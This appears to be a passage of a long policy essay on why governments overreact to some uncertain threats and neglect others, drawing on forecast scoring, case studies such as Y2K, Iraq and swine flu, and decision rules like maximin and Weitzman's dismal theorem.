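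The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of an attack is 10% but reports 40% to make sure that ministers pay attention. Exaggerating doubles the analyst's expected score, from 0.18 to 0.36.

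Scoring analysts' forecasts helps separate how likely a threat is from how much risk to accept. A leader who considers a 1% chance of an attack intolerable can make that case to the public, but should not press analysts to report a higher figure. Tetlock and Mellers would also let leaders see scores that give extra weight to misses or to false alarms, as long as everyone can see the weights.

Tetlock and Mellers propose a second remedy, adversarial collaboration, which Daniel Kahneman developed for disputes between psychologists. People with opposing views agree in advance on what each side expects and how far a surprise should change their minds. For example, officials who are 90% confident that China's aims are defensive might agree to lower that figure to 75% if its navy becomes more aggressive than they predicted. Tetlock and Mellers admit that such collaboration is hard to arrange even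 among psychologists, and that politicians who use intelligence as a weapon may not want to take part.

The evidence for scoring is better. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in the fourth year, 2014–15, of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 of them to be judged on their accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or on both. Intelligence agencies had mostly relied on standards for reasoning, partly because it seems unfair to blame analysts for bad luck.

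Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months. In a separate comparison, forecasters held accountable for accuracy also did better than those not held accountable for anything. But those judged on reasoning wrote explanations that helped others make better forecasts. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and wrote more useful explanations than those judged only on accuracy.

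This is strong evidence that scoring can improve forecasts, although Tetlock and Mellers helped test their own idea. The volunteers were highly educated enthusiasts who would not be questioned before Congress if they were wrong. The tournament could not show whether scoring would stop politicians from blaming agencies for an honest forecast that turned out badly.

### When the event is too rare to score

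Agencies often object that they deal with unique events, and Tetlock and Mellers take this seriously. If an analyst gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events the analyst rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

For the rarest disasters, the series of forecasts needed to compare experts would be far too long. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. After a quiet year, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.000002. Both are almost perfect on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten and the experts may disagree completely about what the government should do. An expert who always says the chance is zero gets a perfect score every year until the disaster happens.

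Agencies could partly avoid this problem by evaluating many unrelated forecasts together. Out of 1,000 events, about ten should happen if each has a 1% chance, but only about one if each has a 0.1% chance. A forecaster who can tell 1% events from 0.1% events has shown some skill with small probabilities. But skill at forecasting coups or epidemics may not apply to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

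The preparedness paradox also makes warnings harder to score, because a sound warning can look wrong if people acted on it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call this a self-negating prophecy and give Y2K as a much-debated example.

A more practical approach is to score forecasts of the steps that would have to come before a disaster. In March 1976 the CDC's advisers could have forecast whether swine flu would spread beyond Fort Dix by June, or during the southern hemisphere's winter. The answers would have arrived before vaccinations began in October. A run of wrong forecasts would have given the government a reason to reconsider, though good scores would not have proved that an adviser was right about the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918.

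## Which features separate overreactions from neglected threats?

Every government faces frightened voters and fears blame, but the responses in the five cases differed greatly. The table lists seven features that might explain why. Pandemics have two columns because governments reacted strongly to flu alarms and weakly in the years between them.

| | Y2K | Iraq, 2003 | Flu alarms, 1976 and 2009 | Pandemic preparation in quiet years | Asteroids | Gene splicing |
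|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Excessive for minor devices | Overreaction | Partly overreaction | Neglect | Neglect until 1998, milder since | Proportionate, then slightly excessive |
| Fixed date | Yes | No | Roughly, the next flu season | No | Only for a tracked object | No |
| Visible adversary | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recent related miss | No | Yes, two | No, but recent pandemics or scares | Often a false alarm instead | No | No |
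| Who paid for precaution | Each organisation | Taxpayers, soldiers and Iraqis | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | NASA | Biologists |
| Who risked blame for inaction | Managers | Leaders and intelligence agencies | Leaders and health officials | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Biologists |
| Responsible agency | Temporary council | Several | CDC and WHO | Yes, with unsteady funding | NASA | NIH |
| Could new evidence lower the alarm? | Yes, but it came late | Yes, but officials discounted it | Yes, within months | Hardly | Yes, for a tracked object | Yes, within a few years |

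A fixed date seems to prevent neglect without causing overreaction. Companies could not delay their Y2K repairs past the end of 1999, whereas a health department can always put off buying masks for another year. Governments stayed calm about asteroid 2024 YR4, which had a possible impact date, but overreacted to Iraq, where the only deadline was the one they created by sending an army. To prevent neglect, the date has to come from the threat itself. NASA had finished less than half of its asteroid search when the 2020 deadline set by Congress passed.

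Iraq was the only case with a visible adversary, and the response to it was by far the costliest overreaction. *The curse of the Black Swan* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) gives some evidence that foreign enemies cause unusually lasting fear. An American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about one in four million a year, even counting the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the end of 2001, about 40% of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim, and that share hardly changed in the following years. Worry faded much faster after an American bombed a building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

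However, the United States had responded mildly to earlier attacks by foreign enemies. After a bomb killed 241 American troops in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan withdrew the rest. After another destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the government opened an investigation. An adversary alone is therefore not enough to produce an overreaction. In Iraq's case there were also two recent misses and a group of officials who already wanted a war. A single case cannot show which of these mattered most.

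### Do disasters change policy?

Similar disasters can have very different effects, which weakens the popular explanation that a recent disaster causes sudden action. Mueller and Stewart compare the September 11 attacks with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Canada had about a tenth of the American population, so its loss was proportionally similar. It tightened airport security and began a police investigation but did not go to war.

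Mueller and Stewart conclude that an event's consequences depend mostly on how people react to it, not on its size. This is true but nearly circular, because the reaction is what needs explaining. Canada could not fight a distant war, and many Canadians saw the bombing as India's tragedy because most of the victims were of Indian descent.

A broader study also counts against focusing events as a general cause of policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues studied 85 countries over eight years and found that neither the number of natural disasters nor the harm they did was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. A country's level of development and the type of disaster made no difference either, according to Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction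 measures unconnected* (2021).

An average like this can hide exceptions, such as South Korea's reforms after its MERS outbreak, and some reforms take longer than eight years. But governments seem to use disasters as opportunities only sometimes, and not always to address the problem the disaster exposed. In Mueller and Stewart's view, supporters of the Iraq war used the attacks of 2001 to pursue an aim they already had.

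### Who took the blame and who paid

Expected blame for inaction fits the table better than dates, adversaries or recent misses. People acted in the four columns where particular individuals expected to be blamed for doing nothing, while governments neglected the threat in the two where hardly anyone expected it. But blame is hard to separate from attention, since people expect blame mainly for threats that others are already watching. It also can't explain why the overreaction to Iraq was so much worse than the one to gene splicing.

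Whether decision-makers bear the burden of their own decisions may help separate overreactions from neglected threats. The biologists who wrote the first gene-splicing rules had to work under them, so they had a strong reason to relax them once the evidence improved. The leaders who chose to invade Iraq left most of the burden to other people. In 2009, health bodies recommended precautions without being accountable for the economic cost.

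Overreaction seems more likely when the people who decide on a precaution do not pay for it, even if their organisation does. Organisations paid for their own Y2K repairs and still checked harmless equipment, but the managers who ordered the checks were spending their employers' money to protect their own reputations.

### Long neglect and sudden bursts

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain swings in policy by a shortage of attention, not of information. Lobbyists, researchers and officials supply governments with more warnings than anyone can follow. An ideal policy-maker would combine them in an index:

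L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator, such as the number of flu cases, and each w is its weight, which depends on how relevant and reliable the indicator is. If governments adjusted their policies to an index of many indicators with fairly similar weights, the yearly changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones.

American budgets from 1947 to 2003 show a different pattern, with too many tiny changes and too many huge ones. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to policy-makers ignoring most indicators until something draws attention to them, and then suddenly taking them very seriously. For example, policy-makers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

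A burst of spending can be a late response to a neglected threat rather than an overreaction. Suppose the money needed to manage a threat grows by $10 million a year and a government ignores it for ten years. When the government finally notices, it has to add $100 million at once, which looks like panic but only makes up for the delay. Some of the Y2K spending in the late 1990s made up for earlier delay in this way.

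Pandemic funding fits well with the pattern of long neglect and sudden bursts. But Jones and Baumgartner do not claim to predict when a burst will come, and their budget figures cover all kinds of programmes, many unrelated to threats. Crises also do not always produce bursts. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, found that economic crises made change in social, environmental and morality policy more gradual. The crisis may take up the attention that other problems would need.

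*Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) tests the related idea that mistakes build up when governments are slow to notice or correct them. It uses data on financial crises and natural and technological disasters in 70 countries over 60 years. The risk of disaster tended to be greater in countries where information flowed less well and where more people or bodies could block a decision. The data cover disasters, so they would not include costly responses to threats that never materialized.

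### Threats that nobody has experienced

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that one reason governments pay so little attention to the rarest threats is that societies have no chance to learn from experience with them. In the "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Communities can see that damage and learn from it to cooperate.

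The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects it to worry less than they do about rare catastrophes. People cannot remember an example of such a catastrophe, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. The law is also a weak deterrent, because no court could make anyone pay for damage on that scale.

The slow start of the asteroid search fits this account, and so does the warning about mirror bacteria, which came from scientists. Y2K does not, because governments and companies spent heavily on it even though nothing like it had happened before. The difference is probably that each company expected to suffer from faults in its own computer systems and could protect itself by repairing them. An asteroid search protects everyone, so no company or city has much reason to pay for it.

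Wiener also argues that the best reason to act early is that people cannot learn from experience, not just that they are uncertain. The case against making mirror bacteria relies largely on the same reason.

### Lessons, silos and preferences

Meyer looked for causes that neglect and overreaction have in common. His pilot study covered three cases of each and rated three possible causes. In the table, "significant" means a cause affected the scope and scale of the failure, and "necessary" means the failure as a whole depended on it.

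| Case | Misapplied lessons | Institutional silos | Strong prior preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neglect** | | | |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Significant | Significant | Necessary |
| Ukraine, 2014 | Significant | Necessary | Significant |
| **Overreaction** | | | |
| Iraq, 2003 | Significant | Insignificant | Necessary |
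| Swine flu, 2009 | Necessary | Significant | Significant |
| Icelandic ash cloud, 2010 | Significant | Necessary | Insignificant |

Officials misapply lessons from an old threat when they overestimate how closely a new one resembles it. American central bankers had coped with the collapse of technology shares in 2001, so they thought they could also cope if house prices fell. British leaders had seen critics of the 1999 intervention in Kosovo change their minds, and expected the same with Iraq.

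Judgement can be distorted in a silo, an organisation that concentrates on one kind of threat and hardly consults anyone else. The European Commission's trade department led the negotiations with Ukraine before 2014 and treated them as ordinary trade talks, with too little thought for how Russia would respond. Strong preferences can have a similar effect. Before the financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage investments paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to be optimistic.

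Meyer rates silos as insignificant for Iraq, but he describes one. The Pentagon dominated the planning of the invasion, so decision-makers did not benefit from the State Department's expertise on the risk of sectarian violence. The missing expertise probably affected the occupation more than the decision to invade. But Meyer's ratings cover the scope of a failure, and he counts Iraq as an error of scope, so a rating of "significant" would be more consistent.

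The study is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Meyer chose the three factors on the condition that at least two were present in every case, which partly explains why they fit so well. He also included no successes, such as Asilomar. The biologists there had a strong preference for continuing their research and worked in something of a silo, having invited few experts on infectious disease, but they still produced proportionate rules.

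The three causes also make it hard to predict whether a state will overreact to a threat or neglect it. Meyer suggests that failure makes institutions more alert to similar threats and that success makes them complacent. The intelligence agencies' mistakes before 1991 and 2001 fit this pattern, but success in Kosovo encouraged Britain to act.

He also expects overreaction when one organisation has all the responsibility for a threat, and neglect when responsibility falls between organisations, as it did with the FBI and the CIA before September 2001. NASA is a counterexample. It had sole charge of the American asteroid search for years but spent very little on it, probably because the search competed with space exploration for money. An agency in charge of a threat can keep a programme going through quiet years, as BARDA did with pandemic vaccines, but its response may still be too large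 or too small.

### Changing course

New evidence could have lowered the alarm in most of the cases, but only in some had anyone planned to act on it. The biologists at Asilomar expected to revise their rules, and astronomers expected the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth to change. In 1976 and 2003, leaders received reassuring evidence but still went ahead with mass vaccination against swine flu and the invasion of Iraq.

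A plan for revision separates the proportionate responses from the overreactions better than any feature in the first table. But scientists largely controlled the response in the two cases that went well, while presidents had publicly committed themselves in the two that went badly. The cases therefore can't show whether such a plan would have restrained Ford or Bush.

A leader may also overreact on purpose to calm a panic, as Maor argues happened in the 2008 banking crisis. Within a month of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the US Congress set aside $700 billion, which it cut to $475 billion when the banks had recovered. Other governments hold back on purpose. Maor cites Britain's flood policy, which favoured measures worth having whatever happened to the climate and proved inadequate when the predicted winter floods came.

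To prove that a disproportionate response was deliberate, Maor wants evidence that policy-makers saw it as disproportionate, chose measures likely to make it so and debated the decision carefully. Iraq comes closest to meeting the first condition, since Cheney, in his one percent doctrine, rejected any proportion between evidence and response. The 1976 vaccination programme is a less clear case. The health secretary feared blame, but he also wrote that a million Americans would die, and if he believed that, he would have thought the programme proportionate.

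Deliberate neglect is even harder to prove, because a minister can leave a stockpile to run down without ever recording a decision.

### Are some states more cautious than others?

If some states were generally more cautious, it would matter less how each threat came about. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested the common stereotype that Europeans are cautious and Americans take risks. They collected 2,878 risks from published lists, most of them academic, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the two were equally strict or the researchers could not tell.

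| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout, or no information | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Changed back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The average score was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990. When Hammitt and colleagues weighted each score by how confident they were in it, the change over the whole period was small, equivalent to 3% of the risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

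The political scientist David Vogel argued that Europe became more cautious than the United States around 1990. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied that only five of the 100 risks followed this pattern. In their separate case studies, Europe became stricter about genetically modified food and toxic chemicals, while the United States became stricter about mad cow disease, tobacco and terrorism.

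Vogel objected that the sample gave minor risks the same weight as important ones. Wiener and colleagues answered that policy on tobacco and fine-particle pollution, arguably the two deadliest risks in either book, had shifted towards greater American caution. But Vogel's objection is stronger for catastrophic threats, because one of them could matter more than all the other risks combined. The scores also leave out enforcement, and because they are relative, a danger that Europe and America both ignored would score zero.

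Even so, national character seems a poor explanation, because the same country can respond strongly to one uncertain threat and weakly to another. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction it had not found, while it was spending about $4 million a year on searching for asteroids.

### The problem with famous cases

With only five cases, a feature can easily separate overreactions from neglected threats by luck. If each case were clearly one or the other, and a coin toss decided whether it had a particular feature, that feature would have a one in 16 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. With seven such features, there would be a 36% chance that at least one did so.

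Selective memory can also create a false pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings have a fixed date, and governments overreact to 10% of each kind. That makes 10 overreactions with a date and 90 without. If people remember all 10 with a date but only 15 without, 40% of the overreactions they remember will have had a fixed date. Dates will seem to cause overreaction even though they made no difference.

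Meyer chose cases that had attracted news coverage as possible fiascos, and he acknowledges that others may be hidden or forgotten. The five cases here are also famous, and they leave out scares that officials sensibly ignored and threats that an agency dealt with using few resources before most people had heard of them. Without these, we cannot tell how often blame, silos or a recent miss led to a good decision.

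The verdicts are open to dispute too. Fear of blame led managers to spend a great deal of money on Y2K repairs, which was wasteful if Quiggin is right but useful if defenders of the repairs are right. The verdict on asteroids depends on rough assumptions about how many people an impact would kill.

Researchers could reduce these problems by choosing warnings at random, much as Hammitt and colleagues chose risks. They could draw the warnings from old newspapers and official risk registers, then ask judges to assess each response using only what officials knew at the time. If the judges did not know how the threat turned out, hindsight could not influence their verdicts.

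## How should a state decide when the probability is unknown?

A government can use the action threshold only if it has some estimate of the probability of disaster. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses threats for which people can list the possible bad outcomes but cannot say how likely any of them is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and it is an extreme form of deep uncertainty. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has worked on the problem for many years, and he describes the end of his article as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

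### Using a rough probability anyway

A state that refuses to estimate a probability still makes decisions that imply one. If it turns down a $1 billion precaution that would halve a $1 trillion loss, it acts as if the chance of disaster were below 0.2%. If an official states a rough estimate, others can at least dispute it.

The decision can depend on how officials combine conflicting estimates. Suppose nine experts put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is about 1%, five times the threshold, but the median is 0.01%, far below it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for calculating the expected loss. But using the average lets one alarmed expert determine the policy, and gives any adviser who wants action a reason to exaggerate.

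### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle allows officials to act without an estimate of the probability. In its mild form, lack of proof does not justify waiting. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that this form may push governments to deal with neglected problems, but it leaves open how much they should do. A stronger form requires governments to avoid any step that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objects that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so this form would forbid them all. In October 1976, for example, vaccinating everyone risked side effects, while holding back risked a pandemic.

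Another rule, maximin, does give an answer. Officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. Suppose a ban would prevent a possible $1 trillion disaster but cost $900 billion. A state that followed maximin would adopt the ban, although the ban is worth its cost only if the disaster is more than 90% likely. Under maximin, as under Cheney's one percent doctrine, officials treat a possible disaster as a certainty.

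Sunstein nevertheless finds maximin attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same choice, because the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to justify removing a tiny chance of it. The third is that very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty. This is a limited defence, since a state needs a separate rule mainly in the fourth case. Even there, Sunstein sees a problem with maximin if removing the danger would cost a great deal or mean giving up large benefits.

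Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, supports a ban on mirror bacteria because the worst outcome of a ban is the loss of some useful products. It gave much less support to invading Iraq, because a cornered Saddam might have used any weapons he had.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, economists often ignore the most extreme outcomes because they are unlikely. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this can be a serious mistake. Whether it is depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their harm rises as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and smaller chances of losing $2 trillion, $4 trillion, $8 trillion and so on.

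| When the loss doubles, its probability | Expected loss from the first four outcomes | Total as worse outcomes are added |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by three-quarters | $10bn, $5bn, $2.5bn, $1.25bn | Approaches $20bn |
| Falls by half | $10bn, $10bn, $10bn, $10bn | Grows without limit |
| Falls by 30% | $10bn, $14bn, $19.6bn, $27.4bn | Grows without limit, ever faster |

The amount of money people can lose is limited, but Weitzman measures harm to their welfare. Economists usually assume that a loss hurts more the poorer people already are. Under a common version of this assumption, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the previous one, so the harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero.

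Weitzman also explains why probability may fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and an analyst knows its spread exactly. An outcome at least five standard deviations below the average then has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance rises to about one in 3,700, because the true spread may be much wider than the estimate. Distributions in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly have "fat tails".

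In Weitzman's model, leaving out constants, the probability of a disaster of size s eventually falls like 1/sᵐ, where m increases with the amount of evidence, while the harm grows like eˢ. The expected harm from disasters of that size therefore behaves like

eˢ / sᵐ

If m is 10, this is about 0.000002 when s is 10 and about 53,000 when s is 50. More evidence raises m, so the rapid growth starts at a larger s, but no finite amount of evidence prevents it. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

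One objection is that civilisation can end only once, so the harm must have a limit. Weitzman does set a limit, but his answer then depends heavily on where he sets it. In one of his examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a multiple of 100, which is roughly how economists value an individual life, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody knows the right multiple for a civilisation.

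Weitzman thought the theorem applied much better to climate change than to asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. He admitted he did not know how much extra caution it justified, or whether following it literally would stop all progress.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem held only under special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he looked for fat tails in the economic record of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common in poor countries, but the probability of a decline fell quickly as its size increased. At a rate near the middle of his estimates, each further halving of a country's remaining income is about one-eighth as likely as the one before. For the expected harm to grow without limit, each halving would have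 to be at least eight times as harmful as the one before, which is more than economists usually assume.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the declines was a global collapse, so those countries could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid while they recovered. Weitzman argued that a limited record provides little evidence about events worse than any in it.

Nordhaus has two better objections. First, if harm had no limit, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit. Second, the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst impacts, their probability would be no reason to choose one policy over another. When a state applies the action threshold, it should therefore count only the share of the loss that its precaution would remove.

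Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this critique. He cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form, and pointed out that standard climate analyses also rested on arbitrary assumptions about damage at extreme temperatures. Two formulas can give similar estimates of the damage from a small rise in temperature and enormously different estimates for a large one. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) examined the dispute using fat-tailed distributions in a climate model. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on extreme outcomes, but the weight given to the future could still matter.

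Nordhaus suggests a sensible check that works without settling the dispute. Suppose officials are deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. They work out the best distance by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat this with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the analysis gives no best distance, and they should say so instead of quietly choosing a cut-off.

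### What standard values of life would justify

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, keep the estimated loss finite by valuing each life at the same fixed amount American regulators use. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade.

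They then consider a ten-year American programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume it would cost $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value used by the Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on concern for future generations.

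Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit from the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, not from the 1.85%. They defend the assumption by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The overall risk still matters, because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. The table shows how much of that risk the programme would have to remove to be worth $400 billion. The last column uses the Department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate.

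| Chance of catastrophe in the decade | Share to remove, cautious values | Share to remove, main values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.185% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.0185% | Impossible | Impossible |

The case for the whole programme is therefore strong if Ord's estimates are right, doubtful if they are ten times too high, and hopeless if they are a hundred times too high.

The parts of Shulman and Thornley's proposal depend on the disputed probabilities to very different degrees. More than 90% of the costs they itemise are for pandemic measures, and they can argue for these without estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. If such pandemics come once a century,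 the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them. At the higher estimate of 2% to 3% a year, they would have to prevent only 7% to 10%.

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk but at most $10 billion of the spending. Even on the cautious values, spending $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by one in 65,000. Someone who thinks Ord's 10% is wildly exaggerated could still support it. It is harder to judge whether the money would lower the risk at all, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts also disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

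### How low should the bar be?

Before a state considers spending billions on a threat, somebody has to decide that the warning deserves attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Price, a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge centres that study existential risk and the future of AI, wrote after the journal *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. In his view, anyone who dismisses such a warning must be very sure of being right, because a mistake could be disastrous.

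His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the real chance at about one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude guide for AI. The comparison is hard to apply because a new technology has no equivalent of a flight. A one-in-10-million risk each year is very different from the same risk each time a company releases a product.

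Investigating a warning can be justified at a much lower probability of disaster than acting on it. Suppose a $10 million study has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to halve a $1 trillion loss. Leaving aside the cost of the remedy, the study is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. A $10 billion precaution that halves the same loss is worthwhile only above 2%. Price's burden of proof is therefore reasonable for deciding whether to study a threat, but dangerous when the next step is drastic. For example, the lack of proof that Iraq had disarmed was a good reason to send inspectors but a poor one to start a war.

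Price also considers the objection that anyone could then demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that officials should rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A fixed budget for investigations would also help, since studying 1,000 warnings at $10 million each would cost $10 billion.

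### Preparing without predicting

A state can also choose first steps that it will not regret much if the threat turns out to be small. Suppose a full response costs $10 billion, but for $500 million the state can prepare now and decide in a year, when an agreed indicator will show whether the threat is growing. If there is a 10% chance that it will need the full response, preparing first costs $1.5 billion on average, which is $8.5 billion less than responding fully now. Preparing first is therefore the better choice unless the delay adds more than $8.5 billion to the expected loss.

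Agreeing on an indicator in advance makes it harder for leaders to explain away bad news, or to continue a response out of pride after good news. In 1976, the spread of swine flu beyond Fort Dix could have been such an indicator. The graded containment rules for gene splicing were similarly adaptive.

This approach fails if the warning comes too late to act on, which is the main argument for banning mirror bacteria outright. Weitzman saw a related difficulty with climate change, because the full effect of past emissions may take centuries to appear. He also pointed out that heavy spending on clean energy could be a costly, irreversible mistake, so delay is not always the riskier choice.

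Another way to rely less on prediction is to build capabilities that work against several threats. If a $1 billion laboratory network would halve the loss from one $1 trillion disaster, it is worth building when the probability of that disaster is above 0.2%. If it would do the same for five equally likely disasters of that size, the threshold for each falls to 0.04%. But general tools often work less well than specialised ones. A network that removed a tenth of the loss from each of the five would be worth no more than one that removed half the loss from a single disaster.

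Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose such capabilities for AI crises. They sort scenarios by features such as whether someone intended the harm, and try to cover every combination of features instead of picking the most likely scenarios. Raters then judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. Officials can use the ratings to find capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or ones that matter only in the worst scenarios.

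In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, where mobilisation fell to 4% of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use rose to 32%. If larger studies confirm the high rankings, a government could start improving coordination before its experts agree on how likely or serious the danger is.

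These results are tentative, because the team did its own rating and nobody rated a capability more than twice. The method also does not remove probability entirely, because if planners treat all scenarios equally, adding more of one kind gives that kind more weight. An American planning exercise in the 2000s used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues also leave open when a government should pay for capabilities it does not need immediately.

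### Who reviews a threat that no agency owns?

These rules help only if an official has the job of applying them. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the costs and benefits of major regulations. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Institute for Law and AI), points out that OIRA mostly waits for an agency to propose something. It can therefore restrain an excessive rule, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein wanted a central office to do, but it does not normally examine a decision to do nothing. Courts, similarly, often strike down new rules but hardly ever order an agency to write one.

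This matters most when no agency is clearly responsible. The Environmental Protection Agency has at least some authority over greenhouse gases, but in 2022 Livermore could not identify a default agency for advanced AI or engineered organisms. An agency that has never had to consider a threat will not send OIRA a proposal about it.

Livermore wants OIRA to lead a regular review of catastrophic risks, working with other agencies and holding at least one round of public comment. The reviewers would look for measures worth their cost, including regulations, new laws and research funding. They would start with the backlog of neglected risks and then update their work as new threats appeared.

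OIRA has taken a more active role before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" urging them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that this work may have taken staff away from something more valuable. OIRA was already short-staffed, so he thinks Congress would have to fund a new review. Reviewers would also be comparing costs and benefits in areas where probability estimates are weakest, and a president could ignore their advice.

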